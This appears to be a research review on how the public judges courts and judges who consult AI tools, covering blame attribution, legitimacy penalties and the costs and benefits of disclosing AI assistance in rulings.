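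This differs from Lima and colleagues' result for advisers, perhaps because the two studies asked different questions. Aydin and Malle asked whether people approved of the adviser giving that advice, while Lima and colleagues asked whether the adviser deserved praise for what happened afterwards. Someone may think that software should not advise on parole and still admit that it got a case right.

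Wording had a large effect in Lima and colleagues' data. They asked half their participants about protecting the defendant's rights and the other half about preventing another offence. The wording about rights raised praise for decision-makers by 1.4 points and blame by 0.5, while the choice between human and AI changed praise by less than 0.5 points and blame hardly at all. How much credit a judge gets for a release may depend more on whether people see it as protecting liberty or as preventing crime than on whether software was involved.

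### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, except that here the human protects the technology. Critics of risk assessment could fairly ask whether the judge who "keeps the final word" has been put in this position.

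The idea fits only if the judge has little control, gets more blame than that control justifies and shields the software from blame. The first condition is partly met. A judge has full control over the decision but none over the score, and may not be able to find out how the software produced it. In Kentucky, judges set bail by telephone within a few minutes. A judge who has so little time and can't see the formula has less practical control than the law assumes.

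The second condition is hard to test because it requires a standard for how much blame the judge deserves. The nearest evidence comes from Ozer and colleagues' study, where participants blamed the judge slightly more after the judge followed an algorithm, but this may only reflect the wording of the stories.

Other evidence suggests that people hold humans less responsible when they have less control. Liu and Li found that people held a reviewer least responsible when the reviewer mainly checked the AI's work, even though that arrangement should produce a crumple zone. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged supervisors of human workers similarly, so they seem to have applied an ordinary rule about supervision. That rule would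 still count against judges, because the law gives them full authority over the decision, however little time they have to use it.

The third condition does not hold in most of these studies. In Ozer and colleagues' study, participants blamed the algorithm as well as the judge, and in Lima and colleagues' study, participants blamed AI advisers about as much as human ones.

A crumple zone is more likely where the rules don't let people blame the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 36% of the mock jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of all of it going to the company that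 had deployed the AI.

Something similar could happen to judges. An appeal court can reverse a judge's ruling and voters can remove a judge, but neither can do anything to a risk score. People who blame both the judge and the score might therefore direct all their anger at the judge. This is a guess, though, because the mock jurors were dividing legal fault for accidents.

Blame may also depend on whether the public hears about the company behind the tool. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their hacking story who had either skipped safety tests or ignored the results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. They rated the user as less of a cause than before, particularly when the user had only asked for money, but their rating of the AI hardly changed. News that a company never tested its tool properly might therefore reduce the blame on a judge more than news that the tool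 was wrong. Ozer and colleagues' story mentioned the algorithm's designers only to say that they were experts, which gave readers little reason to blame them.

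## Does consulting AI lower a judge's standing before the outcome is known?

A judge who consults AI probably loses a little standing even when nobody knows how the decision turned out. The main experiment on the question found a small loss, and two other teams found no clear loss. A judge who leaves the decision entirely to AI loses much more.

In most of the studies of blame, readers already knew that the decision had ended badly. People who hear that a judge used AI usually don't know the outcome, so the relevant comparison is between a judge who decides alone and the same judge using a decision aid, with no error revealed.

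### The size of the penalty

Fine and colleagues made this comparison by having each participant read about one of their three types of judge, then pick words from a list to describe what they had read. The researchers scored positive words (such as "honesty") as 1, neutral words ("procedure") as 0 and negative words ("biased") as −1, then added up the scores. Participants also answered the questions on legitimacy and procedural justice.

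| Measure | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Word choice | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Every step down in the table is statistically significant. To see how much of the damage comes from merely consulting AI, one can divide the first drop by the whole drop:

share = (expertise only − expertise and AI) / (expertise only − AI only).

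For word choice, this is 1.61/5.79, or about 28%. The next table gives the shares and Cohen's d, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | Drop for consulting AI (d) | Drop for relying wholly on AI (d) | Share of the whole drop that comes from consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 0.20 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Procedural justice | 0.19 | 0.43 | 39% |
| Word choice | 0.40 | 1.24 | 28% |

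Consulting AI lowers a judge's standing, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. In legitimacy, a judge who consults AI loses nearly half as much as one who hands over the decision, and both losses are modest. Measured by word choice, the loss from consulting AI is twice as large in standard deviations as the loss in legitimacy, but only a little over a quarter of the loss from relying on AI entirely.

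The shares are imprecise. With about 600 people in each group, the approximate 95% range is 22% to 67% for legitimacy, 18% to 60% for procedural justice and 20% to 36% for word choice. A true share of about 30% would fit all three. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference in the size of the drops.

One likely reason for that difference is that the two rating scales ask mostly about judges in general. Only one of the four procedural justice questions concerns the judge in the story. If the story changed only the answers to that question, they would have to fall by 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 points to lower the four-question average by 0.09. For the judge who relied wholly on AI, they would have to fall by 4 × 0.23 = 0.92 points.

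Answers to a single five-point question often have a standard deviation of about 1, so these would equal a d of roughly 0.4 and 0.9, much closer to the word-choice results. The legitimacy scale may mute the effect even more because it includes six statements about judges in general. The word scores are therefore more relevant to a judge worried about personal reputation. For a court system worried about its authority, the small drops on the other two scales are somewhat reassuring. Consulting AI lowered legitimacy by 0.08 points, about the same as the difference between Black and White participants' average ratings (0.09).

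The averages may also hide disagreement. Word scores varied more when the judge consulted AI (a standard deviation of 4.78, compared with 3.17 for the judge who didn't) and more still when the judge relied on it entirely (5.80). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 1% of readers would have used mostly negative words for the judge who didn't consult AI, 12% for the judge who consulted it and 40% for the judge who relied on it entirely. These percentages are rough because the real scores probably don't follow a bell curve closely, but they suggest that consulting AI may put off a minority of people quite strongly while making little difference to everyone else.

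### Bail and sentencing

Consulting AI lowered the judge's score on word choice by 1.16 points in the bail story (d of about 0.29) and by 2.07 in the sentencing story (about 0.50). When Fine and colleagues compared all three judges, the effect of the judge's method on word choice differed significantly between bail and sentencing, but the effects on legitimacy and procedural justice did not. For consulting alone, the difference of 0.9 points on word choice between the two stories has a margin of error of about the same size.

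Fine and colleagues suggest that people associate AI with less human judgment, and that this matters more when the stakes are high. People may also see bail as mainly a prediction, which software might do well, whereas a sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also recruited the bail and sentencing groups separately rather than assigning people at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

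### Were Black participants more open to AI?

Fine and colleagues think so, but their tables offer little support for it. Black participants gave higher procedural justice ratings than the other groups even when the judge used no AI. Their ratings also fell more when the judge consulted AI, by 0.12 points for bail and 0.27 for sentencing, compared with 0.00 and 0.04 among White participants. The overall interaction between race and the judge's method was not significant for legitimacy or procedural justice. The only result that fits the claim is for sentencing by AI alone, which Black participants rated 3.49, White participants 3.21 and Hispanic participants 3.09.

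### Do other experiments find the same penalty?

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Trial Courts* (Zellner, 2025), a student project at Bowling Green State University, also found a penalty. A nationally representative sample of 519 people read about a judge who either did or didn't use an AI sentencing tool, and the judge who used it got significantly lower approval. If the two groups were about equal in size, a significant result means that approval in this sample was lower by at least roughly 0.17 standard deviations.

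Zellner found lower ratings on only some of the questions about the court's legitimacy and procedural fairness. A small effect would produce roughly this pattern, since an experiment of this size would often miss a d of 0.2. The pattern could also mean that people think less of a judge who uses AI without thinking less of the court.

Experiments on fairness provide the main evidence against a penalty for consulting AI. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision as less fair than the human's, both in how it was reached and in how it treated the people involved. They rated the joint decision about as fair as the human one.

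This result doesn't rule out the penalty that Fine and colleagues found. An experiment with 264 people split evenly into three groups has only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants, so a small sample can't explain their finding that human review of an algorithm's recommendation closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

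The control story may be part of the explanation. Fine and colleagues compared the judge who consulted AI with one who "fully relies on their expertise", which sounds like praise. Readers may have rated the judge who consulted AI lower for seeming less expert, whatever they thought of the software. A control story that didn't mention expertise would be a more neutral comparison.

The experiment also did not include a judge who consulted a person. If readers think a judge should know what to do without help, a judge who asked a probation officer for advice might lose just as much standing. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the type of adviser made no significant difference to blame. That finding may not hold for legitimacy before an outcome is known, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole penalty to dislike of AI.

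Participants' comments suggest that many people object less to a judge taking advice from AI than to a judge letting it decide. One accepted the use of AI "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings". Another thought judges could use it as a guide but should not base the final decision on it. Others objected to AI in any role, saying that it can't see the human side of a case or that it would learn from past cases that courts had decided wrongly. Fine and colleagues used ChatGPT to help find themes in the comments and did not count how common each view was, so the comments can only illustrate the ratings.

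The word scores fit this reading. The judge's score fell by 1.6 points between no AI and some AI, and by another 4.2 between some and complete reliance. Ozer and colleagues found a similar objection among people who knew that a pedestrian had died. Here the objection appears without any bad outcome, so hindsight can't be the only reason people dislike a judge who seems to have handed over a decision.

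### Polls about AI in court

Polls show more alarm than most of these experiments do. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that in a November 2025 poll of 1,000 registered American voters, 51% said AI would hurt state courts, 31% said it would help and 18% didn't know. As worded in the poll, the "hurt" option included mistakes that staff can't always catch and a loss of trust, while the "help" option included only speed and efficiency. People who care more about accuracy than speed might have chosen "hurt" for that reason.

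The same poll found that 62% had at least some confidence in state courts, a figure that has stayed between 61% and 63% since 2023. Worry about AI has therefore not yet visibly reduced confidence. This may be because few people know whether their local judge uses AI.

Opinion was also divided before chatbots became common. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use automated risk assessment for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. It also cites a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges to AI. Racial and ethnic minorities in that study approved of AI decisions more than the majority did, though approving of decisions made by AI is different from approving of a human judge who consults it.

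Survey respondents who are asked about "AI in the courts" may picture anything from a search engine to a machine that passes sentence, so researchers need to ask about particular tasks to find out what people object to.

### Does it matter when the software comes in?

Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, did this by dividing a judge's work into four stages:

- gathering information, such as laws, earlier cases and legal arguments;
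- analysing that information;
- choosing the decision, by ranking the possible outcomes and arguments;
- carrying out the decision, which in this survey meant writing the ruling and its reasons.

For each stage, 269 people in Lithuania chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases. They could also call the stage irrelevant, and a few did. Barysė and Sarel ran the survey in May and June 2021, recruiting people through a legal news site, emails, Facebook groups and personal contacts. About a fifth worked in law, and just over half had been to court in some role.

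| Level of automation chosen | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing the decision | Writing the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Low | 20% | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Intermediate | 39% | 19% | 21% | 17% |
| High | 27% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Full | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Respondents favoured more automation for gathering information than for the other three stages. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (full), they chose an average of 2.9 for gathering information and about half a point less for each of the other stages, which did not differ significantly from one another.

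Barysė and Sarel offer several possible explanations, none of which the survey tested. People use search engines every day and may trust software to find things. They may also suspect that judges form an opinion early and then look for information that supports it, and think a program could search more fairly. Or they may think today's software isn't good enough for the later stages.

The wording of the options, which *Algorithms in the court* prints in full, offers a simpler explanation. The intermediate level leaves the judge with much more to do when gathering information than when analysing it. In the gathering stage, the program highlights what looks most relevant, but the judge must still select it. In the analysis stage, the program both analyses and interprets the information, and the judge makes changes only if necessary.

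Most of the difference between stages disappears when the options are grouped by what the judge does. At the first three levels of gathering information and the first two levels of each other stage, the judge still performs the main task or is free to redo the program's work. For gathering information, 69% of respondents chose one of these options, compared with 63% for analysis and 64% each for choosing the decision and writing the ruling. Respondents may have applied much the same rule throughout, accepting software's help with any task as long as the judge doesn't merely check its work.

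This grouping is debatable for the writing stage. At the low level, a program drafts the whole ruling and the judge may accept it, edit it or write a different one, so a judge could sign a draft after barely reading it. Still, only 18% of respondents thought verdicts would be fairest if the judge alone could write the ruling. This result doesn't show how people react when they learn that AI helped with an actual ruling.

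Lawyers differed from other respondents at one stage, writing the ruling, where they preferred less automation by an extra 0.29 points. This difference only just reached significance. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know from experience why a human should write rulings, or may want to protect their own work. They add that lawyers could pass their doubts on to clients, which would give those doubts influence out of proportion to the number of lawyers.

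The Lithuanian results seem to conflict with those of Fine and colleagues. At every stage, over 80% of the Lithuanian respondents thought some automation would produce fairer verdicts than none, whereas American participants rated a judge lower for using some. But the Lithuanians were designing an ideal procedure, while the Americans were rating a person. A person may believe that software would make courts fairer and still admire a judge who doesn't need it.

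The survey may also have encouraged respondents to choose automation. Before asking about the four stages, Barysė and Sarel asked respondents how far they agreed with mostly favourable statements about legal technology, such as that it would save time or reduce mistakes. Four of the five levels respondents could then choose involved some automation, and people often avoid the ends of a scale. These features could have raised the level chosen at every stage without creating a difference between stages.

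Barysė and Sarel call their study exploratory and warn that their sample may not represent Lithuania. The respondents also answered before ChatGPT existed, when Lithuanian judges did not use AI directly. The study is useful mainly for showing that people distinguish between kinds of AI help. Its findings fit reasonably well with how American federal judges report using AI, which is most commonly for legal research.

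### Do people take their lead from judges?

If people took their views of AI from judges, judges could make the technology more acceptable by endorsing it. Fine and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they believed judges trusted them. Among White participants, each extra point of trust they attributed to judges was associated with 0.38 points more trust of their own. Among Black participants, the link was significantly stronger, at 0.65 points.

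In the regression, predicted trust is 2.1 for both White and Black participants who rate judges' trust in AI at 2. Among those who rate it at 4, predicted trust is 2.9 for White participants and 3.4 for Black participants. Black participants were thus more trusting than White participants when they thought judges had a lot of trust in AI, but not when they thought judges had little.

Fine and colleagues conclude that judicial endorsement plays a critical role in shaping public trust, but their data show only a correlation. They measured what participants believed about judges and did not randomly assign that belief, so participants' own trust in AI could have shaped it. People often assume that others think as they do, and someone who trusts AI may suppose that sensible judges trust it too. General enthusiasm for technology could also raise both answers, as could a habit of giving high ratings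 to any question about trust.

Even if a judge's endorsement increases trust in AI, it might not help the judge. In the same experiment, the judge who relied most on AI got the lowest ratings. By endorsing a tool, a judge could conceivably convince people both that it is sound and that the judge relies on it too much.

In a better test, researchers would tell randomly chosen participants that most judges trust a particular tool and the rest that most judges distrust it, then ask everyone what they think of the tool and of a judge who consults it. Fine and colleagues assigned their three stories at random, so they could also use their existing data to check whether participants who read about a judge relying on AI came to trust AI more than those who read about a judge relying on expertise.

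## Does disclosing AI assistance in a ruling lower its legitimacy?

People probably see a ruling as slightly less legitimate when they learn that AI helped produce it than when they believe the judge worked alone. They may see it as no less legitimate than a ruling that a human assistant helped produce. A judge who doesn't disclose using AI avoids the loss only if nobody finds out. In experiments outside the courts, people caught using AI lost more trust than people who admitted it.

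Disclosure is a statement by a court or judge that AI played a part in reaching or writing a decision. Suppose the judge in the burglary case gives written reasons for releasing the man, and a chatbot found two of the precedents. A sentence admitting this could look harmful or harmless, depending on which alternative one compares it with:

- a ruling that doesn't mention how the judge found the precedents, which is the judge's real alternative to disclosing;
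- a ruling that credits a law clerk with finding them, which shows whether people object to AI or to any help;
- a ruling whose use of AI comes out later through somebody else, which shows what a silent judge risks.

Researchers have compared disclosing AI assistance with staying silent about it mainly in workplaces. In the most similar court experiments, the control group is told that the judge or court worked without help. This makes the judge look better than silence would, so these experiments may overstate how much legitimacy a judge loses by disclosing.

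### Identical rulings with different authors

People often give law moral weight beyond its penalties. They may feel they ought to obey it, let it change their view of what is right, or take it as a sign of what others accept. In *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, Avery (2025) calls this moral force law's "halo", a term from Donald Regan, and asks whether it shrinks when AI helps make the law. Avery reports a survey and two experiments, one on court rulings and one on statutes.

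Avery's *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which participants read about a dispute over a statute on the use of a public park. The court's ruling was the same in every version. In one, the court relied solely on its own deliberation, in another it used AI to research the legal issues, and in the last it left both research and drafting to AI and merely approved the result.

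When AI had done the research and the drafting, participants gave the ruling significantly less moral authority. They also thought it less able to shape moral beliefs and less connected to social norms. When AI had done only the research, the ruling still lost some moral authority, but not as much. In the experiment on statutes, participants likewise trusted statutes drafted without AI most and those that AI had drafted on its own least.

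The wording of the ruling never changed, so its quality can't explain the difference. Avery's explanation is that law depends on people listening, deliberating and taking responsibility. Someone who contests a fine in court expects a person to hear her arguments and take responsibility for the decision, which a program might not give her even if it applied the rules perfectly.

One objection is that a ruling binds people because an authorized judge issued it, whoever wrote it. Avery replies that this makes the ruling legally valid but doesn't settle whether people see it as legitimate. That seems right, but the theory explains the loss of legitimacy from AI drafting better than the loss from AI research. A judge who reads what the software found and then decides has still listened to the parties and taken responsibility for the ruling.

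The essay ranks the three versions but doesn't give the size of the gaps between them, so the losses may be small. Avery now describes the evidence more cautiously. The abstract of the 2025 article reports a "clear and unequivocal answer", while the 2026 essay describes the evidence as limited, with few studies and modest samples.

The version with AI drafting also changes two things at once, because the software writes the ruling and the court merely approves it. Participants may have objected more to the court's cursory review than to the software's writing.

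### A computer program in place of a human clerk

Kenya's courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, so cheap help with legal research could be valuable. In *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues tested whether the public would find such help acceptable. They surveyed 2,246 people in English or Swahili, a sample representative of Kenya's population by age, gender and region.

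Each participant read four short cases in which the wording of a rule conflicted with its purpose. In one, the government bans riding a bodaboda (a motorcycle or bicycle taxi) in shopping malls, to prevent injuries to shoppers. Martin rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court, guided by the research of either "a legal researcher" or "a special computer program", then decides that he did or did not violate the rule. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the court's decision was legitimate.

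Courts assisted by a human researcher averaged 3.51, and courts assisted by a computer program averaged 3.49. The study's publicly registered prediction was that the type of assistant would make no difference.

This study was large enough to rule out all but a very small difference. The published test statistic (F = 0.34) implies a standard error of about

0.02 / √0.34 ≈ 0.034,

and so a margin of error of about 0.07 points. The true effect of using a program could plausibly be anything from 0.09 points lower to 0.05 points higher. Individual answers to each case had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4, so even the bottom of that range is a d of less than 0.1. Flanagan and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 25 times as probable if the type of assistant made no difference as if it made one.

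The program lowered legitimacy slightly, by 0.12 points (p = 0.039), in one of the four cases, which concerned a ban on sleeping in a train station. If the program made no difference in any case, the chance of at least one result this strong among four independent comparisons would be about 15%, so this could easily be a fluke. The program's effect did vary significantly between cases in a separate test, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

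The experiment did not include a court that worked without an assistant. Kenyans might rate such a court higher than either of the other two, which would mean that using the program and using a human researcher both lower a court's rating equally.

### Comparison, country or task?

Avery's experiment on rulings and the Kenyan experiment seem to conflict, but they differ in several ways.

| | Avery | Flanagan and colleagues |
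|---|---|---|
| Compared with | A court relying solely on its own deliberation | A court guided by a human researcher |
| AI's task | Research, or research and drafting | Research |
| Name for the software | AI | "Special computer program" |
| What participants rated | Moral authority, moral influence and link to social norms | Whether the decision was legitimate |
| Participants | Modest samples, few jurisdictions | 2,246 people representing Kenya |

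The task a court uses AI for can't fully explain the different results, because using AI only for research reduced a court's legitimacy somewhat in Avery's experiment but caused no measurable loss in Kenya. The task probably does explain why using AI for drafting reduced legitimacy more than using it for research.

The choice of comparison is a more plausible explanation. If people think a court should do its own work, any assistant, human or software, would lower its legitimacy. Avery's design would detect that loss, but the Kenyan design would not. Ozer and colleagues' drunk-driving study fits this, since blame rose slightly with either kind of adviser. It also suggests that people outside Kenya can treat software and human help alike, at least when they assign blame.

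Some evidence suggests otherwise. Aydin and Malle found that participants approved less of an AI legal adviser than of a human one, but they were rating the adviser, not a court's decision.

The participants' country may matter too. Kenyans who face long court delays could be readier to welcome software, although the stories never mentioned delay. Nobody has tested the same story in both Kenya and a country with faster courts, so the effect of nationality remains a guess. The label may also matter, because people may take a "special computer program" to be a search tool that experts built for the purpose and "AI" to be a chatbot that invents cases.

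One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would present the same ruling in four versions: one that doesn't mention help, one that says the judge had no help, one that credits a human clerk, and one that credits AI. If people rated both the clerk and AI versions as less legitimate than the one where the judge had no help, they would be objecting to help in general. Comparing the clerk and AI versions with the one that doesn't mention help would show how disclosure itself affects legitimacy.

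### Why disclosure costs trust at work

Outside the courts, disclosing the use of AI lowers trust fairly consistently. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments on trust in investment funds and in people such as supervisors, professors and analysts. Those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who didn't.

Disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, so a universal rule for courts may not remove the stigma. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. According to University of Arizona News' *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust still fell when the statement specified that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output.

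Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), propose that three perceptions produce this loss: how normal the person's way of working seems (typicality), how much effort and responsibility they seem to put into the job (commitment), and how far the work seems to reflect their own judgment and values (authenticity). In their account, people quickly notice that using AI is unusual, which leads them to consider more deliberately whether the person is committed and authentic.

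In the first step, 130 Americans were asked about an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who reveals that she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. In writing, 76 of them explained their concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Some wrote that she was taking the easy route or outsourcing her job. Others found it insincere to let software handle something so personal.

These answers illustrate the theory better than they test it, because the researchers defined each kind of concern before asking about it. For instance, they described one as whether an activity is "common practice", then found that answers to that question were mostly about typicality. ChatGPT scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scoring. Many of the quoted objections are also to the manager's use of AI rather than to her honesty about it, so disclosure may do harm mostly by telling people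 something they dislike.

The experiment that followed is more informative because it compares disclosure with silence. Ninety-four participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a notice from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. The notice somewhat resembles a ruling, because it announces a serious decision about somebody else.

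Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46). This effect is more than twice as large as the effect on legitimacy that Fine and colleagues found for a judge who consulted AI. But with 94 participants, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be trivial or large.

The director who disclosed also seemed less typical, less committed and less authentic. In separate mediation analyses, the fall in perceived commitment accounted for a loss of 0.63 points of trust, and the fall in authenticity for 0.52. Both are larger than the total loss of 0.43. For commitment, the arithmetic is

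−0.43 − (−0.63) = +0.20.

Among people who saw the director as equally committed, disclosure would have raised trust by about 0.2 points. This might be a small reward for honesty, outweighed by the impression that the director hadn't tried very hard. It could also be noise in a small sample.

Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the experiment can't establish the order of the three perceptions. Low trust might have made the director seem less committed, rather than the reverse.

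The researchers say legal case review still needs testing. Commitment would probably matter there, because a judge who seems to have taken the easy route looks like one who has handed off the decision. The effect of authenticity is harder to predict. Judges already rely on clerks for research and drafting, so they have never had to write every word of a ruling themselves. Readers who don't know this may expect AI-assisted judges to do so, though few judges do.

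If people first judge whether using AI is typical, the legitimacy penalty for disclosing it should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, because fewer people would be surprised enough to start asking questions. Many federal judges have already used AI tools, but this mechanism depends on what the public thinks is normal, and people can't get used to something that courts seldom mention.

### Being found out

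Judges deciding whether to disclose their use of AI also have to consider that somebody else might reveal it. *The transparency dilemma* found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did. In an interview with University of Arizona News, Schilke called such exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

This doesn't mean that disclosure is always the safer choice for the judge. If disclosure costs D points of trust, exposure costs E and the chance of exposure is p, silence costs less on average when

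p × E < D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruling loses 10 points of legitimacy if the judge discloses using AI and 25 if undisclosed use is exposed. Staying silent then loses fewer points on average when the chance of exposure is below 40%. For a judge who used a chatbot to find two real precedents, the chance is probably far lower than that, because nothing in the ruling would look odd.

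The chance is much higher if the software made something up. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including false quotations. The judges officially confirmed the use of AI only in October, when they answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

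Neals also wrote that the intern had violated chambers policy and hadn't disclosed using AI. A judge can't disclose AI use that staff hide, so a disclosure rule that applies only to judges would miss cases like this. Some courts would rather prevent errors than disclose AI use, but requiring clerks to tell the judge when they use AI can also help prevent errors, because the judge then has a reason to check the citations.

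Judges seem to worry more about errors than about stigma. WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) reports that every judge interviewed raised hallucinations as a concern and that the judges connected accuracy with public trust.

The publicly known cases of undisclosed AI use are a misleading sample, because mistakes lead to discovery while accurate research goes unnoticed. People who follow the news would therefore hear about secret use mainly when it went wrong. This could make every later disclosure more damaging to legitimacy, even for judges who checked their work. Public anger about the withdrawn rulings also would not show how people feel about secrecy, because they could be reacting to the false quotations, the use of AI, the failure to check or the delay in explaining.

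### Who won matters more than how the court reasoned

Most people who hear about a ruling learn who won before they learn how the judge wrote it. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, compared how the result and the reasoning affect people's views of a ruling. Their two experiments did not involve AI, but they indicate roughly how much knowing about a court's method is likely to matter.

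In the first, 861 Americans watched a dashcam video of a chase in which police ran a driver off the road, leaving him paralysed. They then read a news story about the court's decision, with an excerpt from its opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the driver or the police won, and whether the reasoning was evenhanded or one-sided. In the evenhanded version, the court called the case difficult, said there were good arguments on both sides and that the loser had made a good point, admitted that the winner had exaggerated, and said it had deliberated a great deal. In the one-sided version, the court treated the answer as obvious.

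Liking the result raised perceived fairness by 20% on average, and evenhanded reasoning raised it by 5%. In the second experiment, with 1,785 people and a protest outside an abortion clinic, the effect of liking the result was about ten times as large as that of evenhanded reasoning. Only liking the result had a significant effect on support for the courts' power in general.

These ratios probably exaggerate the importance of the result in ordinary cases. Robinson and Evans chose subjects that divide Americans, and few people have strong feelings about an insurance contract. Participants also answered only two-thirds of the questions about the court's reasoning correctly, so some may have missed the difference in style. The researchers randomly assigned the result but not whether participants liked it, so some may have liked a decision more because the court seemed fair.

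The Kenyan experiment supports the same conclusion and avoids that last problem, because the researchers assigned both the verdict and the assistant. Rulings that followed a rule's purpose scored 0.19 points higher than rulings that followed its wording, while the gap between human and computer research was 0.02 points. In the train station case, the verdict changed legitimacy by 0.81 points and the assistant by 0.12.

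Disclosure is therefore unlikely to turn many supporters of a ruling against it. It might matter more to people who already dislike the result, since objecting to the use of AI is more respectable than objecting to a loss. In the police chase study, the court's reasoning affected liberals who disliked the result more than others, and they thought the court was fairer if it had been evenhanded. None of these experiments tests whether disclosure also affects the losing side more.

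AI drafting could also weaken one of the few ways a court can appear fair, which is to write respectfully about both sides and state that it deliberated at length. Software can easily produce such a paragraph, so a reader who learns that software wrote it has good reason to doubt the deliberation.

### What judges disclose now

Some judges have disclosed using AI. In 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales called ChatGPT "jolly useful" and said publicly that he had asked it to summarize an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. He already knew what the paragraph should say.

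Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit went further by discussing AI in his opinions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), he asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a word in the disputed insurance policy. In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, he asked them what it means to be "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. He described his questions and the chatbots' answers.

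Both opinions are concurrences, in which a judge who agrees with the result adds separate views, so the chatbots' answers did not decide either case. Such opinions are a safe place to experiment, but a poor guide to how the public would react if a court's main opinion depended on a chatbot.

Birss used AI to save typing on a point he could check from memory, while Newsom treated chatbots' answers as evidence of how people ordinarily use a word. A party could dispute that evidence by asking a different question or using a different model, so disclosure is much more useful to the parties in Newsom's cases than it would be in Birss's.

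Formal rules set a different threshold for disclosure. California's rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require disclosure when the final version of a work for the public consists entirely of AI output. Read literally, this means a court employee who rewrites one sentence of an AI-generated notice no longer has to disclose the use of AI.

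The rule also covers only the work of court staff and judges' tasks other than deciding cases. Under standard 10.80, which covers their work on cases, judges should consider whether to disclose AI-generated content that they give the public. A California judge who publishes a ruling largely drafted by AI therefore has no duty under these provisions to say so.

The perception studies offer some support for a high threshold for disclosure, since the losses were largest when AI did most of the work. If readers care most about software replacing human work, a rule that covers only full replacement would give them the information they most want without stigmatizing more limited uses of AI. But few documents would need a notice, and readers could wrongly conclude that a ruling without one involved no AI.

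Courts may also adopt rules because something has gone wrong. Quebec's 2026 guidelines, for example, followed a judgment that contained invented citations. Rules made after such a case naturally focus on accuracy, which disclosure alone does not improve.

### Should judges disclose?

The best argument for disclosure, which has little to do with reputation, is that parties can contest reasons only if they know where those reasons came from. If a judge adopts a chatbot's definition of a word without saying so, the losing party may spend the appeal disputing dictionary definitions instead of the chatbot's answer. The *Loomis* warnings serve a similar purpose for risk scores.

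Disclosure also protects the honest use of AI in the long run. If the public hears about AI in court only when a ruling contains a fake quotation, people will reasonably associate AI with fabrication. Regular disclosure of careful use would give them a fairer sample. It would also test the objection that courts already use AI without any measurable loss of legitimacy. That is hard to assess now because, as Avery replies, much of this use is hidden from the public.

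The argument against disclosure is that judges who disclose their use of AI lose some trust even when the research is accurate, while colleagues who use it without saying so lose none. Schilke and Reimann warn that mandatory disclosure without robust enforcement would burden those who comply. Enforcement would be difficult in courts, because a list of precedents looks the same whether a person or an AI found it, and checking would mean examining judges' private working papers.

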